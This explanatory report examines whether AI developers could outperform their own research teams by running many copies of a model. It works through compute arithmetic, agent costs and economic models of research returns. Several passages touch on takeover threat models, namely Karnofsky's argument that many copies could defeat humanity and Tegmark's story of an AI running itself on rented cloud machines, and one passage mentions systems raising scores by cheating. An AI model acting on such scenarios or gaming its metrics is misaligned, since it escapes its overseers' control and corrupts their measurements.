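# Can an AI outperform the team that built it by running many copies of itself?

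## The claim and the objection, stated step by step

Some AI researchers expect that an AI system could one day outperform the people who built it, largely because those people can run many copies of it at once. Suppose a company with 500 researchers trains a system that can do the job of any one of them, then starts 100,000 copies. It now has 200 copies for every human researcher, and the copies work day and night. On this view, within months the copies will have done research that would have taken the 500 people many years, and perhaps designed a better system to replace themselves.

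Nobody has done this yet. For it to work, five things have to be true:

1. One copy of the system can do the work of one member of the team.
2. Each further copy costs only the computing power, or compute, that it takes to run it.
3. The team can rent that compute, or already owns it, in large amounts.
4. Many copies together get more done than the team does.
5. The copies can do all the kinds of work that the team does.

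The main objection is that the fifth premise is false. The most striking results in AI research have come from automated proof solvers, which find mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Critics doubt that this skill carries over to research in general, where often nobody can be sure whether an answer is right.

This report covers copies that developers start on purpose, not the separate security problem of an AI that copies itself onto other machines without permission.

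### What a copy is, and what it lacks

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, which engineers call parameters. Training sets them. The computer starts with random values and adjusts them little by little, over weeks or months and on thousands of chips, until the model predicts text well and scores well on practice tasks. Running the finished model is called inference: a computer takes in some text, does arithmetic on it with the parameters, and puts out more text, one token at a time. (A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.)

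That file contains everything the model learned in training, so a second computer that loads it immediately has the same abilities. A laboratory that wants a second chemist has to find another person with twenty years of education, while a company that wants a second copy of a model needs only a free machine with enough memory. It may not even need another machine, because one loaded model can process many separate streams of text at once. "Copy", or "instance", therefore means one running process with its own task and text, and all the copies share the same parameters.

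A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers add a program that acts on that text. The model writes a command, such as one to run code or search the literature. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle can repeat thousands of times, until the agent finishes the task or the budget runs out. The 100,000 researchers in the picture above are agents of this kind.

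Copies of an AI differ from human colleagues in ways that matter for the claim. A copy has no access to what the other copies have found out unless a person or program writes the findings down and passes them on. It also doesn't learn lasting skills on the job, since its parameters normally stay fixed while it runs. It can keep notes and reread them, but after a year on a project it has the same underlying skill as on the first day. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says the missing learning abilities are a real limit on what current models can do at work. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, still expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

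Developers can make up for some of this. If they retrain the model on what one copy learned, every copy gains the skill, which no human team can do. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of training data to disappear soon after AI takes over AI research. That may be right, but the copies would have to take over the research while they still had those limitations.

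### What would show that each premise holds

People can observe whether one copy can do a team member's work. The most direct evidence comes from trials in which agents take on a whole research project, and from the records of companies that already use agents in their own research. A high test score is weaker evidence, because a job includes much that no test covers.

Almost by definition, running another copy of a model takes only more chips, but the copies would also need chips for their research. AI research consists largely of experiments, which usually involve training or testing another model. A hundred thousand AI researchers with no chips to spare could do theory and write code, but their experiments would have to wait. Even Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argues for something close to the claim, grants that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and runs into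 more compute bottlenecks, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

How many copies a company could run depends on how much processing one copy needs, how much exists, and what it costs. Large numbers are plausible because training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, and the company can use the same chips to run copies of the model when training ends.

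The step from many copies to more output than the team's is harder. Copies of one model start from identical parameters, so they tend to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes, and a thousand of them may spend a day rediscovering the same thing. Some work is also hard to divide. Economic models are one source of evidence, since economists have long studied how research output changes with the number of researchers. Researchers can also run controlled experiments, giving the same problems to one copy, then ten, then a thousand, and comparing the results. Reports of large runs on real problems are a third source, though they usually lack a comparison group.

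The premise that a model matches one team member is easily confused with the broader premise that it matches the team at every kind of work. Besides writing code, people on a research team decide which of forty possible experiments gets the chips, notice when a wonderful result comes from a bug, and give up on a line of work that has gone well for two years because it leads nowhere. Suppose a model matches the team's best programmer but can do none of the rest. The company can then have 100,000 excellent programmers, but only its original people can tell them what to do. We should therefore look for evidence of transfer, meaning that skill at one kind of task carries over to other kinds.

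### The objection from proof solvers

The case against transfer starts from how the proof solvers work. Many of them write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. During training, developers can let the model attempt many problems and adjust it toward whatever passed the check, a method known as reinforcement learning. When the finished system faces a new problem, they can start thousands of attempts and keep one that the checker accepts, without anyone having to read the failures.

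Both advantages shrink without a checker. Training has no reliable score that is easy to compute. A thousand attempts at an open-ended question yield a thousand candidate answers, and somebody has to judge them, which may be as hard as the research itself. The objection therefore applies to the fourth premise as well as the fifth. Adding copies improves results fairly directly when a problem has a checker, but otherwise the people or programs that judge the answers can become the bottleneck, however many copies the company runs.

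Recent history gives the objection some support. In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson thought it would pass one more benchmark without suddenly becoming generally capable. In a later conversation, *Grant Sanderson*, Patel concedes that Sanderson was right. An AI reached gold standard in 2025, and office work continued. Similarly, Patel now says that GPT-6, a more recent OpenAI model, can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize each, but cannot edit his videos.

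These cases show that AI can be far better at mathematics than at other work. They don't show how much worse it is at AI research, since video editing and AI research are different jobs. Patel's conclusion is nearly the opposite of the critics'. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI systems asking powerful new questions, but replies that AI research needs this less than mathematics does. A company wants a model that trains more cheaply or performs better, and it can measure both.

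If Patel is right, the claim needs only a weaker fifth premise. The copies would only have to do enough of the team's work to produce a better model, which could then do more. Economists of AI call this process a software feedback loop. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel reads out and answers, thinks he has passed over the hard part. Someone first has to choose a score that is worth improving and that a system cannot raise by cheating, and she regards this as most of the work of building general AI. The disagreement is thus partly about what AI researchers spend their time on, and evidence from mathematics cannot settle that.

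### Three senses of "outperform"

To outperform a team can mean three different things, and people who argue about the claim often have different ones in mind.

*Volume* means doing more work of the same kind. If the team runs 20 experiments a month and the copies run 2,000 of similar quality, the copies outperform the team on volume. This is the easiest sense of "outperform" to satisfy, and it follows most directly from having many copies.

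*Speed* means finishing the same work sooner. Adding copies speeds up only the work that can be done in parallel. If a ten-month project includes four months of waiting for training runs, it will still take four months even if the copies do everything else instantly. Adding copies can therefore make it at most two and a half times as fast. Going faster than that requires shorter runs or a way to learn the same thing without them.

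Outperforming the team on *difficulty* means solving problems that the team could not solve at all, or not in any reasonable time. The popular phrase "smarter than its creators" suggests this sense. Many copies might solve such problems by trying more approaches than people would have patience for, but they might fail if a problem needs an idea that no copy can have.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals.

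Bostrom sorted systems by the source of their advantage, whereas volume, speed and difficulty describe what a system gets done. If a staff of copies is a superintelligence at all, it is most naturally a collective one, and also a fast one if each copy thinks faster than a person. Copying alone does not improve quality. Bostrom thought that collectives do best on problems with parts that workers can solve in parallel and check separately, so his account already allows for the worry about proof solvers. He also thought that a superintelligence of any one form could in time develop the technology to create the other two. Much of the claim's appeal rests on this possibility, because it would let a large number of copies eventually produce a system of higher quality.

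### Where the idea comes from

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the oldest part of the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His core argument depended on how good one machine is at design and did not require copies.

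The economist Robin Hanson introduced copies to the argument in 1994, when he wrote about what would happen if engineers could scan a human brain and run it as software. He returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson was interested in labour markets. An employer could train one such mind and then copy it as often as the hardware allowed, so the number of skilled workers would depend on the supply of computers instead of on births and schooling. Premises two and three are recognisably his, but he was writing about copied people, who have the full range of human abilities, so the objection about transfer does not apply to them.

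In 2008 Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single small project might build a self-improving AI that would pull ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many groups trading tools and ideas, as it had in earlier economic transitions, so that no one team would get far ahead. Neither had systems like today's to examine, and both argued largely from analogy, Yudkowsky to evolution and Hanson to economic history.

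The physicist Max Tegmark combined these ideas in the story that opens *Life 3.0* (2017). A small team inside a company builds an AI that is worse than people at many things but extraordinarily good at programming AI systems. The AI improves its own design, and the team then runs it on rented cloud machines, where it earns money by doing small online tasks. The story is fiction and proves nothing, but Tegmark's AI begins with a narrow skill and gains others later, much as Patel expects real systems to.

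Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the argument from numbers in a 2022 essay called "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined". He deliberately assumed AI no smarter than people. He estimated that the compute used to train such a system would be enough to run hundreds of millions of copies, and argued that this many would be dangerous even if they got no smarter. The essay shows how much could follow from numbers alone if AI had human-level ability in every area, but Karnofsky puts less effort into defending that assumption.

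The best-known version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision* reproduces some of the assumptions behind the phrase. Amodei supposes that the resources used to train a model can later run millions of instances of it, that the model absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that the copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that by "geniuses" he means machines with the genius of Nobel Prize winners in numerous fields, such as chemistry and engineering. Amodei returned to the theme in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that he expects computing clusters large enough to run millions of instances by about 2027 and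 compares the result to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel laureates.

Amodei's list defines what he calls powerful AI. It assumes the breadth of ability that critics dispute, so it cannot count as evidence for that breadth. He was also more cautious in 2024 about what a "country of geniuses" would achieve than the phrase suggests. He predicted that millions of fast geniuses would speed up biology only about ten times, making 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because experiments take time, data are limited and institutions move slowly.

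Christiano gave the most recent full statement in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, in a lecture series that the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists under alignment, oversight and coordination. He founded the Alignment Research Center, helped to invent the training method behind modern chatbots, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. According to the summary published with his lectures, AI is starting to automate AI research, as it has already automated mathematics, and progress will be much faster within a year or two. The result could soon be billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. BetaKit reports that there could be billions of agents in four years, if progress since 2018 is any guide.

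Christiano's version differs from Karnofsky's in what the copies contribute. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes his worry that automation will bring "rapid increases in the quality and quantity of labor" applied to AI research. More copies increase the quantity of labor, and the better models they help build increase its quality. His argument can therefore start with a model that can't yet do everything, as long as early gains in AI research lead to the remaining abilities.

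He presents his probabilities as judgements. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at maybe one in three if developers do not slow down. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that his estimate for a sustained acceleration had risen from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on data in which he had low confidence. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel he sees only a 10 to 20% chance, over the next three years, of a feedback loop in which better AI keeps producing faster progress from a fixed pool of chips. Kokotajlo, on the same programme, put it above 50%.

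## How many copies rented compute can run

Two of the five premises are that each further copy costs only the compute it runs on and that the team can get that compute in large amounts. A few public numbers are enough to check both roughly. A company that can train a leading model can run at least thousands of copies of it, and probably millions if it uses most of its chips to run them. A small team can run tens or hundreds for as long as its money lasts.

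### From a training run to a staff of copies

Let N be the number of parameters in a model and D the number of tokens in its training text. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as the research institute Epoch AI explains in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only that part.) Training costs about three times as much per token. The computer runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes 2N operations, and then works backward through it to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4N more. So:

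- Compute to train the model: 6 × N × D
- Compute to generate one token: 2 × N
- Tokens that the training compute could generate: 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

N cancels out. A larger model is more expensive to run, but it was also more expensive to train by the same factor.

Suppose D is 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta reported for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The compute that trained the model could then generate 45 trillion tokens. Spread over a year, that is 1.4 million tokens a second, enough for about 35,000 copies that each write 41 tokens a second, a figure from a real run discussed below. If the training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 127,000 copies at once for the next 100 days.

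One copy may do more or less work than one employee. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, estimates that people think at about 10 words a second. A copy writing 41 tokens a second produces about 31 words a second, and it works 168 hours a week instead of 40. If each of its words were worth as much as a word of human thought, one copy would do the work of about a dozen employees. Nobody knows whether its words are worth that much, and the answer surely differs from task to task.

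Several factors change the figure of 35,000. The rule doesn't account for chips being much less busy when they generate text than in training. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. Dean assumes that chips run at 40% of their theoretical maximum speed in training, and that OpenAI's chips ran at about 10% when serving customers in 2024. Those percentages reduce the 35,000 copies to about 9,000.

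Engineers can recover much of the loss by serving many copies together, so that a single reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. This helps less when the copies have long contexts, meaning a lot of text in view at once, because the chip also has to read a separate stored record of each copy's context. Epoch AI estimated how much text all the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate with Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model at the time of the estimate. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input they could generate 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million. At 41 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 490 million copies with the shortest inputs and 12 million with the longest. Agents that work for days on code and experimental results need long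 contexts, so the number that could run is nearer the lower end.

Reinforcement learning raises the figure. The 6ND formula covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers now use much of their training compute for later stages, including reinforcement learning, and they can run copies on those chips too. In the example, a developer that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the first stage could run 70,000 copies instead of 35,000. Dean estimated that the later stages made up about 40% of OpenAI's training compute in 2024 and expected them to exceed 90% at the leading company in 2027.

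Tools and experiments further reduce the number of copies, since they use some of the same chips. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% to run their experiments, because running more researchers would leave too little compute for experiments.

### What an agent costs per hour

In September 2026 OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents reached a solution about 88 hours after the first of them started and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, so each agent wrote an average of about 148,000 tokens an hour, or 41 a second.

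OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the public page for the company's leading released model, lists a price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price the 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, or about $7.40 per agent-hour.

This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI used an unreleased model whose running cost is unknown and which it describes as significantly more capable than Astra. The number of agents also varied, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems once this one looked promising. If the average was 5,000, each agent wrote 82 tokens a second and cost nearly $15 an hour, though the total stays the same.

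The sum also leaves out the cost of reading. At each step an agent reads its instructions, its notes and what it has done so far, and OpenAI charges for that text too. For Astra, it charges $10 per million input tokens, or $1 per million for text the system has recently processed and cached. The table applies these prices to an agent that writes 148,000 tokens an hour, using the two higher ratios of reading to writing from Epoch AI's estimate. It also includes GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model for which OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens.

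| Model and what the agent reads | Cost per agent-hour |
| --- | ---: |
| GPT-6 Sol, output only | $1.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, output only | $7.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 25 cached tokens read per token written | $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 128 cached tokens read per token written | $26 |

Other estimates of the whole bill vary widely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives told reporters the solution cost "millions of dollars". *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) prices all 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote, including those for other problems, at $15 million. The headline of Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* (2026) puts the cost above $40 million. The cost of the tokens that the agents read could account for a gap of that size. If the agents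 read 25 tokens for each one they wrote, and none of the text was cached, the Navier–Stokes tokens alone would cost $39 million at Astra's prices.

These are also the prices customers pay, whereas a developer pays only what it costs to run its own model. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Patel thinks Anthropic's margin on its Fable models is probably above 80% this year. At that margin, an agent-hour that sells for $7.40 costs the developer less than $1.50. Patel also values a software engineer at over $250,000 a year, or about $125 per working hour. Even the most expensive row of the table is far below that, so the second premise seems to hold as long as an agent doesn't need many hours to do what a person does in one.

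### Published estimates of how many copies

Karnofsky's estimate that hundreds of millions of copies could run for about a year is the largest for the compute used to train a single system. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, derives it from a report in which human-level AI takes far more compute to train than to run. Under the 3D rule, 300 million copies could each write 41 tokens a second for a year only if the training run were equivalent to about 130,000 trillion tokens, more than 8,000 times the amount in the example above.

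Developers have built useful research agents with far less training compute than Karnofsky assumed, so the compute from one training run can support far fewer copies than he estimated. His estimate of the total number of copies has held up better, because the world now has so many chips. Hundreds of millions of copies of a good open model could conceivably run with short contexts on all the Blackwell chips, though no single developer controls them all.

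Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI had enough compute for tens of millions of digital workers. They counted in units of human work and included only tasks that AI could already do, which they considered a narrow set. Epoch AI, which published the piece, calls the calculation speculative.

Later data lead to a similar estimate. Analysts compare fleets of different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is around a fifth of the computing power of all the Blackwell chips sold by then, so by the Kimi figures it could run somewhere between 2.5 million and 100 million copies if it did nothing else. OpenAI's fleet has grown since, and agents can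 do more tasks. But the copies are still limited to tasks that AI can do, which is the fifth premise again, and more chips do not remove that limit.

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 is the most detailed. In it, the leading company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of that year, on 6% of its compute. Dean also calculates how a company could run fewer copies at higher speed. A thousand of the specialised chips he expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. They could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, but total output would fall by a factor of about 15 because the chips would serve fewer copies each time they read the model's parameters.

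This forecast has held up well where we can already check it. Dean expected the leading company to have an average of 1 million H100-equivalents during 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from about 400,000 to 1.7 million over the year. Dean forecast 18 million worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts about 20 million sold. The specialised chips, the models that would run on them and the 6% share are still predictions, and the 6% share comes from a part of the forecast that Dean labels a best guess.

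In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his estimate of millions of instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed. We can check this for 2027 using Dean's numbers. If the leading company in early 2027 used all its compute to run copies, instead of 6%, it could generate about 1.15 billion tokens a second. That is enough for more than 8 million copies at ten times human speed (roughly 130 tokens a second each), but fewer than a million at a hundred times, even before accounting for the efficiency lost at higher speeds. "Millions" is therefore a reasonable projection at the slow end of Amodei's range, if the company stops training, experimenting and serving customers.

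The AI Corner's *AI labs control world compute* reports the fastest projection at second hand. OpenAI would go from about 10 million AI labourers this year to 100 million next year and a billion the year after. The projection multiplies two trends: frontier compute grows four to five times a year, and the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three. If the second trend describes training compute, as such figures usually do, the compute needed to run a copy may not fall as fast. The projection also holds ability constant, but companies have usually used efficiency gains to build more capable models, which need more compute per copy.

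### Renting the chips

The largest AI companies already rent computers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mainly use chips rented from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. This year Anthropic also agreed to rent from a competitor, xAI. According to Epoch AI's report on frontier laboratories, Anthropic is renting all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

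Renters can also bid for computing capacity that the largest AI developers don't use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute used less than half. Much of the rest served other purposes, such as choosing what people see on social media. But OpenAI and Anthropic's share is rising. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says about a third of the compute coming online this year is for them.

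Rents are rising too. In July 2026, Dwarkesh Patel put the spot price, which customers pay for chips without a long contract, more than 40% above its February low. His figures imply about $1.90 an hour for an H100. Blackwell chips are faster and cost more. Google reportedly pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice their spot price. Latent Space (2026) also put SpaceX's rental deals at over $10 per chip-hour, which it called a very high rate. Large developers pay extra partly because they need many chips in one place and have to keep their models and their customers' data secure.

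How quickly a company can get chips depends on whether they already exist. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Before installation, someone has to make the chips, build the data centre and supply the power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that these delays add up and become longer as the amount of compute grows. Anthropic's April 2026 contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of capacity will take years to deliver in full.

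Dean expected chip production to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and the difficulty of packaging it with the processors. More memory bandwidth would be especially useful for running copies, since reading from memory is what slows them down. Power is another constraint. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027, at least a fivefold increase in two years.

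Patel attributes recent growth in AI compute, about threefold a year, to three factors that multiply together: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories, and 1.8 from production lines that used to make chips for other devices. He expects AI's share of one of the most advanced kinds of chip production to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Little will then be left to take over, so the third factor cannot last. With only the other two, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

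Epoch AI roughly estimates that the number of tokens customers want grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. It expects a shortage soon, particularly for the long contexts that agents use, and expects the shortage to raise the price of the best models.

In an essay he wrote in two hours as an experiment, Patel argues that if an AI on one H100 could do a software engineer's job, companies would pay up to an engineer's salary for the chip, about 15 times today's spot price. He doubts that the extra engineers would make each one much less valuable, since economists generally find that skilled immigration does not reduce wages in the long run. As a historical objection, he cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1980 bet with the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would become more expensive over the following decade, which Ehrlich lost. Patel replies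 that chip production responds to demand much more slowly than mining does.

I find the direction of his argument more convincing than the number. -

If the copies are as useful as the claim supposes, other companies will want the same chips for the same purpose, and an agent-hour will cost more than it does today. How much more depends on how many copies are competing for the same work and on how good the cheaper open models become. A company with a long lease is partly protected from the increase, but it cannot serve customers with the chips that run its own copies.

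### What a team could start within a week

A ten-person team would probably begin by buying access to a model like Astra. OpenAI limits a new account to 1 million tokens a minute and raises the limit as the customer spends more, up to a published maximum of 40 million. An agent that writes 41 tokens a second and reads 25 tokens for each one it writes uses about 64,000 tokens a minute. If the limit counts both reading and writing, a new account can run about 16 of these agents, and an account at the top level can run about 625. With cached reading, running 625 agents for the week would cost about $1.2 million.

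The team could also rent chips and run an open model. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips, if the team could find one to rent, would cost about $68,000 for a week at the spot price that Patel's figures imply. By Epoch AI's estimates, the rack could run nearly 10,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 with short contexts, or about 240 with very long ones. However, Kimi K2.6 is weaker than the best closed models.

A frontier laboratory already has its chips and only has to reassign them. OpenAI says that it heard on 1 September the rumours that prompted its Navier–Stokes effort and had a solution on 5 September, so it must have started the first agents within about a day. If its model needed as much compute to run as Kimi K2.6, 10,000 agents with very long contexts would occupy about 3,000 Blackwell chips. Even if the model needed ten times as many chips, that would be less than 5% of the fleet OpenAI had at the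 end of 2025. If OpenAI had set aside 6% of that fleet, the share in Dean's forecast, it could have run between 150,000 and 6 million copies of a Kimi-like model, depending on context length.

The ten-person team could not close this gap within a week by spending more. A budget of $100 million would pay for about 54,000 Astra agents for seven days, but OpenAI's published limits would allow only about 625 unless the team negotiated special access.

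## What economic models say more researchers produce

Economic models offer a way to estimate what a company would gain by running a thousand AI copies for every employee. Economists first built these models for human researchers, mostly to explain economic growth, and several have recently replaced the people in their equations with AI copies. The equations are simple enough to work through by hand, but the inputs are uncertain, and modest changes to them can turn a forecast of runaway progress into one of progress that fades.

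### The research production function

Let S be the quality of AI software. If better algorithms let a company reach the same performance with half the compute, S has doubled. Let L be the number of researchers. The standard equation is then:

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, such as 10% a month, and c is a constant.

The parallelisation exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when a company adds researchers. Doubling the number of researchers, L, multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ = 1, progress is twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, it is only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because many of the researchers try the same ideas.

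The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. At β = 1, a team that needed one year to double S needs two years to double it again.

A human team grows only when the company hires. If copies do the research on a fixed stock of chips, their number grows in proportion to S, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Replacing L with S makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(λ − β). The software feedback loop accelerates if λ is larger than β, with each doubling of S taking less time than the last, and slows if λ is smaller. Economists often write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort.

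Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a small example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, the third a little over a month, and so on. Taken literally, this makes efficiency infinite after eight months. That is impossible, so the model must stop holding before then.

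When a company first replaces a small staff with a huge number of copies, S has not yet changed, so the size of the jump in the pace of progress depends on λ alone. The value of β affects only what happens afterwards. The copies could therefore produce a large burst of progress even if the feedback loop then fades.

### A thousand times more researchers

A thousandfold increase in researchers is modest compared with what running many copies of an AI might provide. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's compute could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models.

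The table shows how much faster software would improve with 1,000 times more researchers, before S has had time to change.

| λ | Effect of doubling the researchers | Effect of 1,000 times more |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 126 times |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.38 | 2.6 times | 14,000 times |
| 1.40 | 2.64 times | 16,000 times |

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that large numbers of agents will help much with hard problems. In a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, he objects that Chan and colleagues assume each doubling of research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Their supplement supports his reading, since it gives λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, and 2^1.40 is 2.64.

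A λ above 1 is strange because it means researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, so each one becomes more productive as the team grows. The estimation method may explain it. Chan and colleagues averaged figures for three fields of AI from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the equation requires λ times the growth of effort to equal β times the growth of software, so we can infer only the ratio of λ to β from such data, not the size of either. A λ of 0.7 with a β of about 0.5 would fit a steady trend just as well.

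Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, at which software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, and ask how the feedback loop would change it, without multiplying anything by 16,000. The change depends on the difference between λ and β, which is 0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software improves more than ten times as fast as it does now. If λ and β are both halved, r stays the same, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 17 doublings and 32 months.

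Their calculation also leaves out the initial jump. Even at λ = 0.7, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise the pace far more than tenfold on the first day. That may seem absurd, probably because the equation ignores that copies would soon have to wait for experiments.

### Evidence from human researchers

The economist Charles Jones introduced λ to growth theory in his 1995 paper "R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth". He had noticed that the number of scientists and engineers had risen several-fold since 1950, but economic growth had not accelerated. He suggested that researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists now call the "stepping on toes" effect, and that ideas may become harder to find.

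"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured how much research effort it takes to double the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers have doubled that number about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much effort as it had at the start. Over that period, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of density (r ≈ 5). The paper is often cited as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it found returns far above 1 even as ideas became much harder to find. Chan and colleagues point out that the paper measured effort by spending, which includes equipment. With equipment held fixed, r would be lower.

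For AI itself, Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% intervals are wide, and in two fields they extend below 1, in one case to 0.38.

Ho and Whitfill explain why counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. Language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, so counting only language papers misses some of the work that improved the models. Counting every computer vision paper as well would include much irrelevant work. Ho and Whitfill instead tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. By their figures, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, for a combined 3.2-fold increase in research effort. Software efficiency grew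 threefold, which puts r at about 0.96, just under the threshold.

Both methods also have difficulty separating the effect of researchers from the effect of compute, which was growing rapidly throughout. Some algorithms help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a developer trains with a lot of compute and small gains otherwise. Attributing all of these gains to researchers overestimates r for a world where the number of chips stays fixed.

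Research on scientific teams suggests that a team's size can change the kind of work it does. In "Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology", Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They called a work disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the work it built on. Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved from small teams to large ones.

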